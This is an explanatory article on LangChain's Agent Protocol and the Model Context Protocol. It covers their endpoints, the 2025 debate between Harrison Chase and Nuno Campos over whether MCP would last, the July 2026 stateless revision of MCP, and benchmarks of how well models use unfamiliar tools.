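# LangChain's Agent Protocol and its response to the Model Context Protocol

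## The Agent Protocol of November 2024 and how it works

The Agent Protocol specifies a web interface for running AI agents. LangChain, a company that makes widely used software for building applications on language models, published it on 19 November 2024. Six days later Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The two protocols cover different connections, although both companies promised to replace custom integrations with an open standard.

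### Two connections that need a standard

An agent is a program in which a language model runs in a loop. The model reads the task, picks an action, receives the result and picks again until it finishes. Most actions are tool calls, in which the model writes a structured request that names a function, such as `get_order`, and its arguments. The surrounding software then runs the function and returns the result. An agent framework is a library that supplies this software. LangChain's framework, LangGraph, represents an agent's work as a graph. Each node is a step of ordinary code, and a shared state passes from one node to the next. AutoGen and CrewAI are other agent frameworks.

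A web API is a set of addresses, called endpoints, where one program can send requests to another. Every request pairs an address with a verb. GET reads something, POST creates or starts something, PUT and PATCH write or change something, and DELETE removes something. The data usually travels as JSON, a plain-text format of named fields.

The Agent Protocol standardises calls to an agent, while MCP standardises the calls an agent makes to something like a database. Suppose a shop's website passes a customer's question to a support agent, which looks up the order in a database. The website's call to the agent may take minutes, and the agent has to find the earlier conversation again when the customer asks a follow-up question. The agent would receive much the same request if it came from another agent instead of the website. The agent's call to the database is usually short, because the agent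 only sends arguments and gets a result back.

In *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, Anthropic complained that developers had to build a separate connection for every new data source. To address this, the Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024) has the owner of a data source or service run an MCP server, which any AI application with an MCP client can use. A server can offer tools (functions for the model to run), resources (content to put in front of the model) and prompts (templates for the user). On the day of release, Willison (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* that in the first working version, the Claude desktop app started the servers as processes on the user's own computer and exchanged messages with them. Each client kept a session open with its server, and the two sides began by declaring which features they supported. The Model Context Protocol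 (2026) dropped those sessions in its July 2026 revision.

A design rule of the original Model Context Protocol (2024) is that the application keeps the full conversation and a server receives only the information it needs. In LangChain's Agent Protocol, by contrast, the server runs the agent and keeps the conversation.

### The launch post

Gola (2024), writing for LangChain in *Agent Protocol*, identified the problem that agents expose different APIs. Gola observed that most people who did not use LangGraph wrote their own agent software, while others used AutoGen, CrewAI, LlamaIndex or OpenAI's Assistants API. Developers who wanted these agents to work together had to learn a new interface for each. LangChain proposed a common interface that any developer could implement, with or without a framework.

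LangChain also released a new version of LangGraph Studio, a visual tool for inspecting and debugging agents, the same day. The earlier desktop version ran only on Macs and needed Docker, which runs software in isolated environments. The new one installed as a Python package and started a server on the developer's own machine. That server implemented the Agent Protocol, and Studio could connect to any other server that did the same. LangChain published two guides that day as well, one to using agents from other frameworks inside LangGraph and one to deploying them on LangGraph Platform, its commercial hosting product.

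The protocol defines how a client communicates with a service that runs agents, which is narrower than Gola's description of it as a standard way for agents to communicate. The client may itself be an agent, but the protocol treats it like any other client and has no endpoint for finding agents on other services. The guides showed how to combine agents without the protocol, by wrapping an AutoGen or CrewAI agent in a LangGraph node, which can hold any code. To deploy such an agent, a developer made that one node the entire graph. At launch, the clearest use of the protocol was therefore to connect a debugging screen to an agent.

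LangChain's customers already had this interface. Sample output in LangChain's *How to kick off background runs* dates from August and September 2024 and shows threads with the status `idle` and runs with the status `pending`. LangChain wrote up concepts from its own product in a form that others could copy. It described LangGraph Platform as implementing a superset of the protocol. In the current LangChain documentation, the additional features include scheduled runs and saved agent configurations.

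### How the text changed

The README, the explanatory text on the code repository's front page, has gone through several versions, so later features are easy to mistake for original ones. *LLM Agent标准化互操作协议* (AgenticAI, 2025) reposted a Chinese translation from 4 December 2024, about two weeks after the launch. An English copy of *Agent Protocol* from 28 January 2025 matches it. Both have three parts: runs, threads and the store.

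The copy of LangChain's *Agent Protocol* (2024) dated 23 February 2025 adds worked examples, one-off runs that need no lasting thread, and endpoints that describe an agent. The April 2025 copy has a common format for chat messages and new addresses for runs. The OpenAPI file, a machine-readable description of every request and reply, defines the exact fields. Details below that go beyond the README come from version 0.1.6 of that file, as it stood in June 2026.

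### Runs

A run is one execution of an agent. Because agents can be slow, LangChain wanted callers to be able to either start a run in the background or wait for its result. A background run immediately returns an identifier, which the caller can use to check the run's status later or to send a request that the server holds open until the output is ready. A caller that wants to wait from the start can create the run and get its result in a single request. The caller can also ask the server to stream output as the agent produces it, for example step by step or token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one).

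LangChain required that clients be able to reconnect to a stream, but the 2024 interface only partly supported this. A client that lost its connection could rejoin a run's stream but received only new output. LangChain's roadmap included replaying the missed output, which the separate streaming layer in the 2026 specification now does. In February 2025, LangChain still left the details of each stream mode to whoever built the server.

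If a run has not started, the server cancels it immediately; otherwise it stops the run as soon as it can. The OpenAPI file defines two kinds of cancellation. `interrupt`, the default, only cancels the run. `rollback` cancels the run, then deletes it and the saved states it produced, which is useful when half-finished work would interfere with the next run.

LangChain's requirements for servers also include handling failures gracefully and queuing bursts of traffic. No endpoint corresponds to either requirement, so a server could implement the whole interface and still drop requests when traffic is heavy.

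### Threads

A thread is the saved state and history that link several runs into one conversation or task. When the customer in the earlier example asks a follow-up question, the website starts a new run on the same thread, and the agent continues from the state the previous run left. The developer decides what the state contains, such as a list of messages or a half-completed form.

LangChain modelled the history as an append-only log, where each new state goes at the end and the old ones stay. Each entry has a checkpoint, an identifier that clients can use to refer to it. A client can browse the log, copy the whole thread to experiment on separately, or write a new state to correct the agent's mistakes. The 2024 text had a separate `state` address for these corrections. LangChain later moved them into the request that updates a thread. In the OpenAPI file, that request can specify an earlier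 checkpoint to branch from, so a developer can go back to the point before a mistake and try again.

Only one run per thread may be active at a time. The README gives no reason, but the likely one is that two runs starting from the same state could each write a different continuation. Chat users often cause this situation by sending a second message before the agent has answered the first. LangChain's requirements called for customisable handling of such cases, yet the roadmap in the same document noted that the specification forbade concurrent runs on a thread. That item was still in the June 2026 README. The OpenAPI file lists a "409 Conflict" error among the possible responses to a request for a new run, and the request has no field for choosing a different behaviour.

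The choice does exist in LangChain's commercial server. LangChain's *Double texting* describes four strategies:

- `reject` refuses the second run;
- `enqueue`, the default, starts it after the first has finished;
- `interrupt` halts the first run and starts the second;
- `rollback` undoes the first run before starting the second.

LangChain offers this feature only in its deployment product, not in its open-source framework. A client that relies only on the Agent Protocol cannot choose what happens to that second message.

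### The store and the agent descriptions

Threads keep conversations separate, so the protocol also has a store for long-term memory. The store is available from any thread, which lets an agent remember a customer from one conversation to the next. Each item has a key, a value and a namespace, which works like a folder path. LangChain wanted developers to be able to attach memories to a user, a thread, an assistant or a company, and agents to read from several of these in the same run. A client can fetch one item by its namespace and key, search items, or list the namespaces. Search by meaning, using numerical representations of text, was on the roadmap but not in the specification.

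By February 2025, LangChain had added endpoints that describe what an agent can do and what a caller should send it. One request lists the agents on a service. Others return an agent's name and description, or its schemas, which are formal descriptions of the input it accepts and the output it returns. In the OpenAPI file, an agent also declares whether it supports streaming and the common message format.

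A service can implement only part of the Agent Protocol. The OpenAPI file refers to stages, and a server that has not implemented the threads stage ignores any thread identifier it receives. The workplace search company Glean used this flexibility, and the endpoint in its *Create Run, Stream Output* belongs to the runs stage. Callers must authenticate with a token, a mechanism Glean had to choose itself because the Agent Protocol defines no authentication. The first Model Context Protocol (2024) also left out authentication.

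### A support chat, request by request

The README includes a worked example, but its addresses are out of date. In the 2024 text, a client created a run at `/threads/{thread_id}/runs`. By April 2025, LangChain had moved this to `/runs`, with the thread's identifier in the request body, and had updated the README's list of endpoints to match. The examples still had the old addresses in June 2026. The sequence below uses the README's data with the addresses and fields from the OpenAPI file.

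The client first creates a thread. It may supply its own identifier, shortened here, and attach labels of its choosing:

```
POST /threads
{"thread_id": "229c1834-...",
 "metadata": {"purpose": "support-chat"}}
```

The server returns the new thread. A request to `GET /threads/229c1834-...` now shows its status as `idle`, because no run is active on it. Next the client starts a background run on the thread:

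```
POST /runs
{"thread_id": "229c1834-...",
 "input": {"message": "Hi there, what's the weather?"}}
```

The reply arrives straight away with a `run_id` and the status `pending`. There is no separate status for a run in progress, so `pending` has to cover both waiting and working. During this time the agent might call a weather service. That would be a tool call, and it could go through MCP, but the client has no part in it. To get the answer, the client asks the server to hold the line:

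```
GET /runs/{run_id}/wait
```

When the agent finishes, the server replies with something like this:

```
{"run": {"run_id": "...", "status": "success"},
 "values": {...}}
```

A failed run would have the status `error` or `timeout` instead. The README's example again differs from the OpenAPI file, reading the status from the top level of the reply rather than from inside `run`. For the customer's next question, the client repeats the last two requests with the same thread.

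Finally, the client records who the customer is:

```
PUT /store/items
{"key": "profile_jane_doe",
 "namespace": ["user_profiles"],
 "value": {"role": "customer", "displayName": "Jane Doe"}}
```

The server replies with code 204, which means success with nothing to send back. A later request with the same namespace and key returns the profile, even from a different conversation.

The word "superset" fits the features of LangChain's own server better than its exact requests, and a developer who sent it the requests above unchanged would run into trouble. LangChain's *Create Background Run*, the reference page for the commercial product, still lists `/threads/{thread_id}/runs` as the endpoint for starting a run on an existing thread. The request must also include an `assistant_id`, where the Agent Protocol has an optional `agent_id`.

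The content of the input is a harder problem because the protocol lets each developer define it. The weather question is in a field called `message`, while another example in the same README uses `prompt`. Two agents can therefore implement the full protocol and still be unable to process the same request. A caller can read an agent's schema first and adapt the request, which is workable for a programmer but leaves some of the custom work that LangChain set out to remove. The common message format of 2025 helps, but support for it is optional.

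### The 2023 protocol of the same name

LangChain's protocol shares its name with an older one. Tizkova credited Jakub Novak as the older protocol's lead inventor in *Agent Protocol*, a post that E2B's *Community* page dates to 7 August 2023. Novak was the founding engineer of E2B, which provides isolated computing environments for agents. The AI Engineer Foundation originally developed the protocol, according to AGI, Inc.'s *A Universal Standard for AI Agent Communication*, and AGI, Inc. now maintains it.

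AGI, Inc.'s *Agent Protocol* (2023) started from the same complaint as Gola's, that every agent had a different interface, but its immediate aim was to make agents easy to benchmark. Its two essential requests give the agent a task and tell it to carry out a single step of that task. The caller moves the agent forward step by step, while a run in LangChain's protocol continues on its own. AutoGPT, one of the best-known early agents, adopted the 2023 design. In April 2025 the older protocol's repository had 1,158 stars on GitHub, compared with 333 for LangChain's. AgentScope's *Agent Protocol* documentation from 2026 still links to the older protocol's website and describes `/tasks` endpoints. The quickest way to tell the two protocols apart is by their endpoint addresses, which refer to tasks and steps in the older protocol and to threads and runs in LangChain's.

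## The March 2025 debate on whether MCP would last

A little over three months after Anthropic released MCP, two of LangChain's leaders argued in public about whether it was useful or just popular on Twitter. *MCP* (Chase, 2025), published on 8 March, presents their written exchange as a debate. Harrison Chase, LangChain's chief executive, defended MCP against Nuno Campos, who led the work on LangGraph. Chase began by stating the position he would take, admitted that he had been sceptical at first, and ended by asking readers to vote. LangChain did not adopt either view as company policy in the post.

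### Adding tools to someone else's agent

Chase mainly argued that MCP helps people bring tools to an agent they do not control. His examples were the Claude desktop app and the AI code editors Cursor and Windsurf. Each comes with a few built-in tools, and a user who wants another cannot edit the agent's code to add it. Without a shared protocol, the agent would have no way to call the new tool. Chase expected the same need among subject experts who build agents without programming, because they would want to choose an agent's tools but would rarely want, or be able, to change its logic.

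MCP's designers had started from the same problem. In *The Creators of Model Context Protocol*, a Latent Space podcast interview published in April 2025, David Soria Parra of Anthropic recalled constantly copying text between Claude's desktop app and a code editor. Each had features the other lacked, and he couldn't extend the desktop app. He and Justin Spahr-Summers designed MCP to extend AI applications, though he said people often mistakenly think it extends the models themselves.

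Campos replied that Chase was underestimating how closely developers have to fit an agent to its tools. A user could replace a bad web search tool in Windsurf with a good one, but Campos did not count that as a real use case. The exciting promise was that plugging in a single tool could give Cursor abilities its makers had never imagined, and he expected this to fail most of the time. In nearly every production agent he had seen, the developers had to adapt the system message (the standing instructions a model receives), and sometimes other parts of the architecture, to the tools. Suppose someone adds a refund tool to a shop's support agent. The tool's author can describe its arguments, but does not know that this shop wants the agent to check the delivery date first.

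Chase thought such an agent could still be useful, especially for internal or personal work. Good MCP servers would probably come with better tool descriptions than a user would write in a hurry, and they could also supply prompts containing instructions. The point about prompts was weaker, because MCP's designers meant users to select them, much like slash commands in a chat app, and the instructions in a prompt do not help if nobody selects it.

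He also conceded that there was "zero chance" he would use MCP if he were writing an agent himself. LangChain's customers were mostly people writing agents, so its chief executive was defending a protocol that he thought they did not need for their main work. Campos drew his evidence from production agents, whose developers can change the prompts and the code. On this point the two men were discussing different users, and both could be right. They disagreed about whether a general-purpose agent with unfamiliar tools would work well enough for the people who had no alternative.

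### Did models pick the wrong tool half the time?

Campos wrote that LangChain's own benchmarks showed current models failing to call the right tool about half the time, even in agents with prompts and architecture designed for those exact tools. A personal agent that failed that often would not be much use.

He did not name the benchmark. The most likely candidate is LangChain's *Benchmarking Single Agent Performance* (2025), published less than four weeks before the debate. LangChain tested a version of its internal email assistant to find out when a single agent becomes overloaded with instructions and tools. This version was built on LangGraph's ready-made ReAct agent, one of the simplest agent designs.

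The assistant had two kinds of work, scheduling meetings and customer support. Scheduling needed two tools and an average of 1.4 calls per task, and mostly tested whether the model remembered rules about whom to meet and when. Customer support had seven tools and averaged 2.7 calls per task. LangChain wrote 30 tasks of each kind and ran each task three times, for 90 runs per model on each kind of work.

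In one support task, a customer asked for three more deployments of a LangChain product. The agent had to look up the customer, set the new number of deployments and email a confirmation. To pass, it had to make exactly the expected tool calls, and a second model had to judge that the email met a list of criteria.

With only the support tools and instructions loaded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini each passed 83% of runs, o1 passed 77%, and Llama 3.3 70B passed 21%. On scheduling, o1 passed 71%, o3-mini passed 68%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower than both. Llama failed every scheduling run because it never sent the email.

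LangChain then added unrelated areas of responsibility, such as human resources and legal compliance, each with its own instructions and tools. With seven areas loaded, GPT-4o passed 2% of scheduling runs. Scheduling scores also fell sharply for o3-mini but stayed fairly stable for o1.

These results support Campos's remark only loosely. "Half the time" might be a fair rough average across strong and weak models and light and heavy loads, but the best models did much better when they had only the relevant tools. A run could also fail because of a wrong argument, an unnecessary call or a poor email, not only because of a wrong tool. The agent was also only partly tailor-made. LangChain had written instructions for these tools, but it used a stock architecture, gave every model the same wording and acknowledged that a more custom workflow would probably have scored higher.

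The same benchmark contains better evidence for Campos's wider argument. LangChain concluded that both more context and more tools made agents perform worse. Connecting several MCP servers to a general-purpose agent creates similar conditions, since each server adds tools and descriptions to read. However, the experiment added tools and instructions together, so it cannot show how much of the decline came from the tools alone.

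Two older LangChain tests show how much the failure rate depended on the task. In LangChain's *Few-shot prompting to improve tool-calling performance* (2024), models had to choose which search tools to use for a question and fill in the arguments. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 16% with a basic prompt and 52% when the prompt included three worked examples similar to the question. The 52% is close to Campos's "half", and this test measured the choice of tools more directly. But it used a single model call instead of an agent, and the model was a year old by the time of the debate. The test helps Campos's argument because a prompt fitted to the tools more than tripled the score.

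In LangChain's *Benchmarking Agent Tool Use* (2023), by contrast, GPT-4 had 17 tools for looking up people, places and foods and answered 19 of 20 questions correctly. In another task, it had 26 tools, one for typing each letter of the alphabet. Asked to type "aaaa", it typed the four letters and then four more.

Campos granted that models would improve, but he thought users' expectations would rise too, and quoted Amazon founder Jeff Bezos on customers who are never satisfied for long. He argued that only developers who owned the interface, prompts, architecture and tools could keep up. But rising expectations would be a problem for hand-built agents as well. Chase did not dispute the success rate, and replied that he was comfortable betting on better models whatever the rate was at the time. His bet was incomplete, because better models would also improve hand-built agents. Progress would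 therefore help MCP mainly by making general-purpose agents good enough for jobs that nobody had built a special agent for.

### Five hundred tools and 893 servers

Chase also thought it was wrong to compare an agent assembled through MCP with a polished product, because most of the connections people want will never get one. He compared MCP to Zapier, a service that links applications such as email, Google Sheets and Slack. In his view, there are endless possible workflows, and MCP would let people build their own.

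Campos pointed out that LangChain had offered a library of 500 tools for two years, all interchangeable and compatible with any model, yet he had rarely seen them used in production. He asked what MCP added, apart from making people run servers in a terminal on their own computers and limiting them to desktop apps. He thought MCP could at best become another Zapier.

The 500 tools were the best evidence either man offered about actual use, although Campos gave no usage figures. But, as Chase replied, they were tools for developers. A developer who needs a database lookup can write one that suits the agent, and so has little reason to take a generic version from a library. A Cursor user could not have added a LangChain tool to Cursor's agent, so weak demand among developers is weak evidence about demand among Cursor users.

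Chase added that there are far more non-developers than developers. That was true, but it did little to support his case in March 2025, when using MCP often meant starting a server from a terminal. His examples included two code editors, whose users are mostly programmers. These programmers fitted his main argument better than non-developers did, because they did not control the editor's agent but could handle the awkward setup.

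Chase agreed that the setup was bad but expected it to change. He imagined people installing MCP apps with one click and using them on the web. Campos said that this would make MCP more like OpenAI's Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions and tools, and that those were not very popular either. Chase thought Plugins, OpenAI's earlier add-ons for ChatGPT, were a closer comparison, and acknowledged that they had failed too. But he thought MCP differed from Plugins because it already had a much larger ecosystem and models had become better at using tools.

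Campos doubted the first difference. In five seconds he had found a directory listing 893 MCP servers, and he suggested that Chase was counting tweets instead of things people had built. Chase conceded that his Twitter timeline had probably biased him. The count was inconclusive because neither man gave a figure for Plugins and a directory listing does not show that anyone uses a server. Neither mentioned MCP's advantage that one server could work with Claude's desktop app, Cursor and Windsurf, whereas Plugins and Custom GPTs worked inside ChatGPT.

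### Campos's four conditions

Chase asked what would have to change. Campos gave four conditions for MCP to become more than a footnote in the history of AI:

1. **Less complexity.** Campos saw no reason for a tool protocol to handle prompts and model completions as well. (An MCP server could ask the client's model to generate text for it.)
2. **Easier implementation.** MCP let the server send messages and requests of its own as well as answer the client's, so developers had to support traffic in both directions. Campos had read the official reasons and did not think that receiving logs from a server justified the work.
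3. **Use on web servers.** He wanted a stateless protocol, in which each request carries all it needs, so any copy of a server can answer it. If a server instead remembers a session, later requests have to reach the same copy, or the copies have to share their memory. Moving MCP online would also raise the problem of authorisation, which he considered hard to solve across many separate services.
4. **A remedy for lost quality.** Something had to make up for the drop in performance when people plug random tools into an agent that knows nothing about them.

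MCP's designers had chosen much of what Campos objected to. In the Latent Space interview, they said they separated tools, resources and prompts because each should appear differently in an application. They took two-way communication from the Language Server Protocol, which lets many code editors share the same support for a programming language. They also made MCP somewhat stateful because they expected AI applications to depend more on state over time, particularly applications that handle more than text.

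These reasons apply to a protocol that extends rich applications such as code editors, but Campos was judging MCP as a way to call tools over the web, where most of the extra machinery was a drawback. His strongest objection concerned statelessness, since a company running a service for thousands of users has to spread requests over many machines. MCP's designers partly accepted this, and by April they were working on a new connection method that would be simpler to operate.

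A revision of MCP could meet the first three conditions because they concern the protocol's design. The fourth depended mostly on the models of the day and on the companies building the applications. Even a better tool description in the protocol cannot make a model follow it. Campos could therefore be right about every flaw in MCP's design but wrong about its future, if Anthropic fixed the design and models learned to handle unfamiliar tools.

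### The poll and "Why MCP Won"

LangChain asked its Twitter followers whether MCP would last. According to mcp.so's *AI Native Standard MCP Suddenly Goes Viral*, 40.8% voted for a future standard, 25.8% for a passing trend, and 33.4% were undecided. Among those who took a side, about six in ten backed MCP. mcp.so is a directory of MCP servers, and the voters were people who happened to see LangChain's post, so the poll is a rough sign of the mood among interested developers.

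Latent Space, which also publishes a newsletter for AI engineers, was much more confident. Its essay *Why MCP Won* came out within days of the debate. AI News' *not much happened today* (2025), which covered 7 to 10 March, mentioned the essay as the team's own recent work. Latent Space called MCP the presumptive winner among open standards for agents and projected that it would overtake OpenAPI, an older standard for describing web APIs, in July.

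The essay also explains why Chase was seeing so many posts about MCP. Early excitement had faded, but it returned after Mahesh Murag of Anthropic gave a two-hour workshop at the AI Engineer Summit in late February. Recordings and posts about the workshop drew almost 300,000 views in a week. Latent Space had helped arrange the workshop, so it was describing interest that it had encouraged.

Latent Space gave six reasons for MCP's success, roughly in order of importance. MCP was a version of an old idea designed for AI. It was an open standard backed by a large company. That company, Anthropic, had the best reputation among AI developers. MCP's design borrowed from the successful Language Server Protocol. Anthropic had released its own client, 19 example servers and development kits at launch, and had used them itself. Finally, MCP started small and its developers updated the roadmap often.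 Latent Space thought the launch partners and the good documentation had surprisingly little to do with MCP's success.

Most of these are reasons why people adopt a standard, whereas Campos was asking whether it works well once they have. In Latent Space's view, a protocol gets its value from adoption. Connecting ten applications to twenty services would take 200 custom integrations, but with a shared protocol it takes only thirty implementations, one for each application and service. This saves work only if enough people adopt the protocol. On this view, the tweets that Campos dismissed could help MCP succeed, because attention attracts developers, whose servers make the protocol more useful.

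The essay also has an answer to his question about the 500 tools. Latent Space observed that competing projects often came as packages to include in another program, while an MCP server exchanges messages with any compatible client. This technical difference supports Chase's distinction between people who can edit an agent and people who can only use it.

Latent Space had less to say about quality. It expected MCP users to load far more tools than usual because adding them was so easy, and said there were no real benchmarks for large numbers of tools. LangChain had published something close to one a month earlier, and its results suggested that the extra tools would make many agents less reliable.

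The point about a large backer was the most uncomfortable for LangChain. Latent Space argued that developers avoid a standard from a startup that might profit by locking them in, even if the startup has tens of thousands of GitHub stars and tens of millions of dollars in funding. They worry less about a company that seems too big to care. LangChain was a venture-funded startup that sold agent hosting, so the same suspicion could apply to its Agent Protocol.

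## How LangChain adopted MCP, and how the predictions fared

In early 2025, while its leaders were still arguing about MCP, LangChain released `langchain-mcp-adapters`, a separate package that turned tools on MCP servers into ordinary LangChain tools. In the announcement, LangChain promised that developers could use hundreds of existing servers without adapting each tool by hand.

On 20 May 2025, LangChain also gave every agent on its hosting product its own MCP endpoint, so that other AI applications could use the agent as a tool, according to its *LangSmith now supports MCP* (2025). In December 2025, LangChain released version 0.2.0 of the adapters, which could handle images and distinguish tools from different servers. This version also supported elicitation, an MCP feature that lets a tool request information or confirmation from the caller before it finishes.

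*MCP in LangChain* (Runkle, 2026) announced on 3 September 2026 that MCP support had moved into the main package as `langchain.mcp`. It was still in beta and worked only in Python, with a TypeScript version to follow. LangChain built it on FastMCP, a library that manages connections, logins and differences between MCP versions.

### Tools in, agents out

Suppose a developer writes a support agent and connects it to two MCP servers, one for billing and one for documentation. The adapter requests each server's list of tools, with their names, descriptions and arguments. It converts each one into a LangChain tool, and the agent gives the whole set to the model. Both servers in Runkle's example offer a tool named `search`, so the adapter adds the server's name to each, making them `billing_search` and `docs_search`. If a customer asks about an invoice, the model writes a call to `billing_search`.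 The adapter passes the call to the billing server and returns the result to the model.

In LangChain's older package, when a tool reported an error, such as a project that did not exist, the model received the message and could try something else, but the developer's code had to handle a broken connection.

Elicitation takes a few more steps. In another of Runkle's examples, a user asks an agent to book a table for four, and the tool needs a date:

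1. The model calls the booking tool, and the server replies with a request for the date.
2. The adapter turns this reply into a LangGraph interrupt, which pauses the run and saves its state.
3. The application puts the question to the user, who picks 14 September.
4. The application resumes the run, and the adapter repeats the original call with the answer attached.
5. The server finishes the booking.

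LangGraph developers already used interrupts to let a person approve an agent's actions, so they can handle a tool's questions in the same way.

Agent Server, LangChain's runtime for deployed agents, makes each agent available to MCP clients as a single tool at the address `/mcp`. The tool has the agent's name, description and input schema. When a client calls it, the server starts a run and returns the agent's final output as JSON text. If the agent pauses for input, the server uses elicitation to request it from the client, if the client supports elicitation.

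LangChain advises developers to give these agents a narrow input schema, because LangGraph's default schema accepts too many kinds of message for another model to use easily. MCP also lets a tool carry hints about whether it only reads data or might destroy some. Agent Server labels every agent as non-destructive, even one whose tools can delete records, so clients can't rely on that hint.

### The July 2026 revision

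Until July 2026, a client had to open a session before it could call a remote tool. It sent an `initialize` request describing itself, and the server typically returned a session ID for the client to attach to every later request. As Google explained, the ID tied the client to the one container that held the session in memory, which caused the scaling problem Campos had complained about. Restarting the server for an update could disconnect everyone. LangChain's older adapters also opened a new session for every tool call by default, which added a handshake to even a quick lookup.

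The Model Context Protocol (2026) project removed both the handshake and the session ID in its revision of 28 July 2026. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities. Shortened, a search of the billing server looks like this:

```
POST /mcp
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: search

{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search",
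            "arguments": {"q": "invoice 1042"},
            "_meta": {...}}}
```

Any copy of the server can answer this request. The headers also name the operation and the tool, so a gateway can route or limit requests without reading the body. Clients can still ask about a server's features in advance but no longer have to.

Developers can still make their applications remember things between calls. In its May preview of the revision, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project described a shop whose server returns a `basket_id`, which the model includes when it adds an item. The project found that this often worked better than hidden session data, because the model can see the identifier and use it with several tools. However, the model now has to copy the identifier correctly, which software did before.

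Tool lists now come with an expiry time and a note on whether different users may share a cached copy. A client can keep the list instead of fetching it at the start of every run, and `langchain.mcp` has a setting for this. The tools also arrive in a fixed order, which keeps the beginning of the model's prompt the same from run to run, so a model provider can reuse earlier processing.

Elicitation used to require the connection to stay open while the server waited for an answer. Now the server returns a result marked `input_required`, and the client repeats the call with the answers and a piece of data that records the server's progress. Any copy of the server can continue from that point. Supabase, a database company, already ran its MCP server without sessions and had found elicitation hard to support. It now plans to have its tools ask for confirmation before running a query that would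 delete data.

### Campos's three design conditions

The revision came sixteen months after the debate. It fully met one of Campos's three design conditions and partly met the other two.

**Less complexity.** MCP's core is now smaller, but the protocol still does much more than call tools. Campos had objected to two extras, prompts and model completions. Prompts remain, but the MCP project has deprecated model completions, a feature called sampling, and now tells server developers to contact a model provider directly. Sampling will keep working for at least a year. The project has also added optional official extensions for interactive interfaces and long-running tasks.

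**Easier implementation.** The MCP project has cut back the two-way communication that Campos disliked. It has deprecated logging, and a server can now request input only while it is handling a client's request. Clients can still open a stream to receive notifications of changes. Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* says the revision removes a huge part of MCP's complexity. But for now, clients must support both the old and new versions, which is one reason LangChain handed the work to FastMCP.

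MCP's stateless core is what Campos asked for. Toniato (2026) wrote in *The age of stateless MCP* that the old design's problems became obvious once remote servers moved from demonstrations into production. This supports Campos's judgement that statelessness was essential for running MCP online.

Authorisation, Campos's other worry about moving MCP online, is still hard, and the MCP project reports that developers spend most of their integration time on it. OAuth, the usual standard for granting an application access to an account, assumes that the application's developer has registered with the service in advance, but an agent may connect to a server its developer has never heard of. MCP originally let clients register themselves automatically. Kenton Varda, whom Willison quoted in November 2025, thought automatic registration might be the most important advance in the specification. The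 July revision deprecated it in favour of documents in which clients describe themselves. MCP's solution is workable but still changing.

### How well models use unfamiliar tools

Campos's fourth condition was a remedy for the drop in quality that comes with unfamiliar tools. Several benchmarks now test how well models use such tools, with real MCP servers and a generic agent.

In September 2025, his estimate that models failed about half the time still looked reasonable for difficult work. *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 127 tasks using five servers, which gave access to Notion, GitHub, a file system, a PostgreSQL database and a web browser. Models made an average of 17.4 tool calls per task, and a script checked whether they had left the files, pages or database in the right state. The agent was a simple loop with no task-specific instructions.

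The best model, GPT-5, completed 52.6% of tasks on a single try but succeeded on all four tries for only 33.9%. It passed 76% of the database tasks and 42% of those in Notion. Wu and colleagues suspected that models had seen less training data for remote services such as Notion. Scores have risen since then. LLM Reference's *MCP Mark Verified* lists Kimi K2.7 Code, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 81.1% in June 2026 on a revised version of the benchmark.

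*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 1,000 tasks, 36 servers and 220 tools. In each task, the model gets 6 to 37 tools and needs about four of them on average, but the request never names a tool or server. One task asks for a paper's abstract and details of the company's most engaging advertising campaign. Another model scores the answer against a list of facts, and an average of 75% across those facts counts as a pass.

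Meta's Muse Spark came first among the 20 models in the paper, with 82.2%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 came last, with 40.2%. By October 2026, Scale Labs' leaderboard listed Muse Spark 1.1 at 88.1%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 at 85.8%. Scale changed its scoring and tool-call limit in April 2026 and rescored the models already listed, which raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 62.3% to 69.8%. Scores from before April are therefore not comparable with later ones.

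Bandi and colleagues also looked at why models failed, which bears on Campos's remark about the wrong tool. Picking the wrong tool was the main cause of only 9% of failures. About 63% came from problems such as misunderstanding the task, stopping too early or drawing the wrong conclusion from the results. For the original Muse Spark, picking the wrong tool was the main problem in fewer than 2% of tasks.

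Larger collections of tools are harder for models to use. In *MCP-Bench* (2025), weaker models did noticeably worse as the number of servers grew, while the strongest were less affected. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) tested 12 models on 95 everyday tasks, with 527 tools to search. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 79% of the tasks, but most models managed only 30–50%, and nearly half of all errors were failures to find the right tools. The same Claude model passed 28% of MCPMark's tasks, so a success rate for "MCP tools" means little unless you know the task.

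None of these benchmarks compares the generic agent with one that a developer has tailored to the same tools, so they cannot measure the loss of quality that Campos described. Tailoring may still be worth the effort, but the best models now pass nearly nine in ten of MCP-Atlas's tasks without it. Every model there is given the same tools, so the wide gap between the top and bottom scores must come mostly from the models. The better models that Chase bet on have done more to meet the fourth condition than any change to the protocol.

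### Half a billion downloads

MCP's adoption also supports Chase's prediction. Soria Parra (2025), in *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*, counted 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits and 10,000 active servers in December 2025. Nine months earlier, the directory Campos found had listed fewer than a thousand servers. By July 2026, the MCP project reported close to half a billion downloads a month, a figure Runkle repeated in September.

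Downloads are a poor measure of use, because automated systems fetch the same package every time they build a program. A better indicator is the number of MCP tool calls by ChatGPT users, which Runkle said rose 98-fold during 2026 and more than doubled in August alone. Runkle gave no starting figure, so the total could still be small, but these calls are close to the use that Chase had in mind, since ChatGPT's users do not control its agent. On the server side, Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, reported that agents now make nearly 20% of its interactive queries each month.

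Chase also predicted that MCP would move from the terminal to web applications, with installation in one click. The first part came true, since remote servers now work with ChatGPT and Claude. But in 2026, Willison found that connecting a custom server to either product's ordinary chat interface could take quite a few steps.

His expectation that non-developers would build agents with MCP is harder to confirm. LangChain made Fleet for them, a product that uses MCP and requires no programming. In August 2026, Chase wrote in *Why managed agents are the next big thing in agent building* that Fleet kept attracting requests for technical features such as custom code, partly because LangChain's audience is mostly developers. This is better evidence about LangChain's customers than about non-developers in general, but it is not the result he had predicted.

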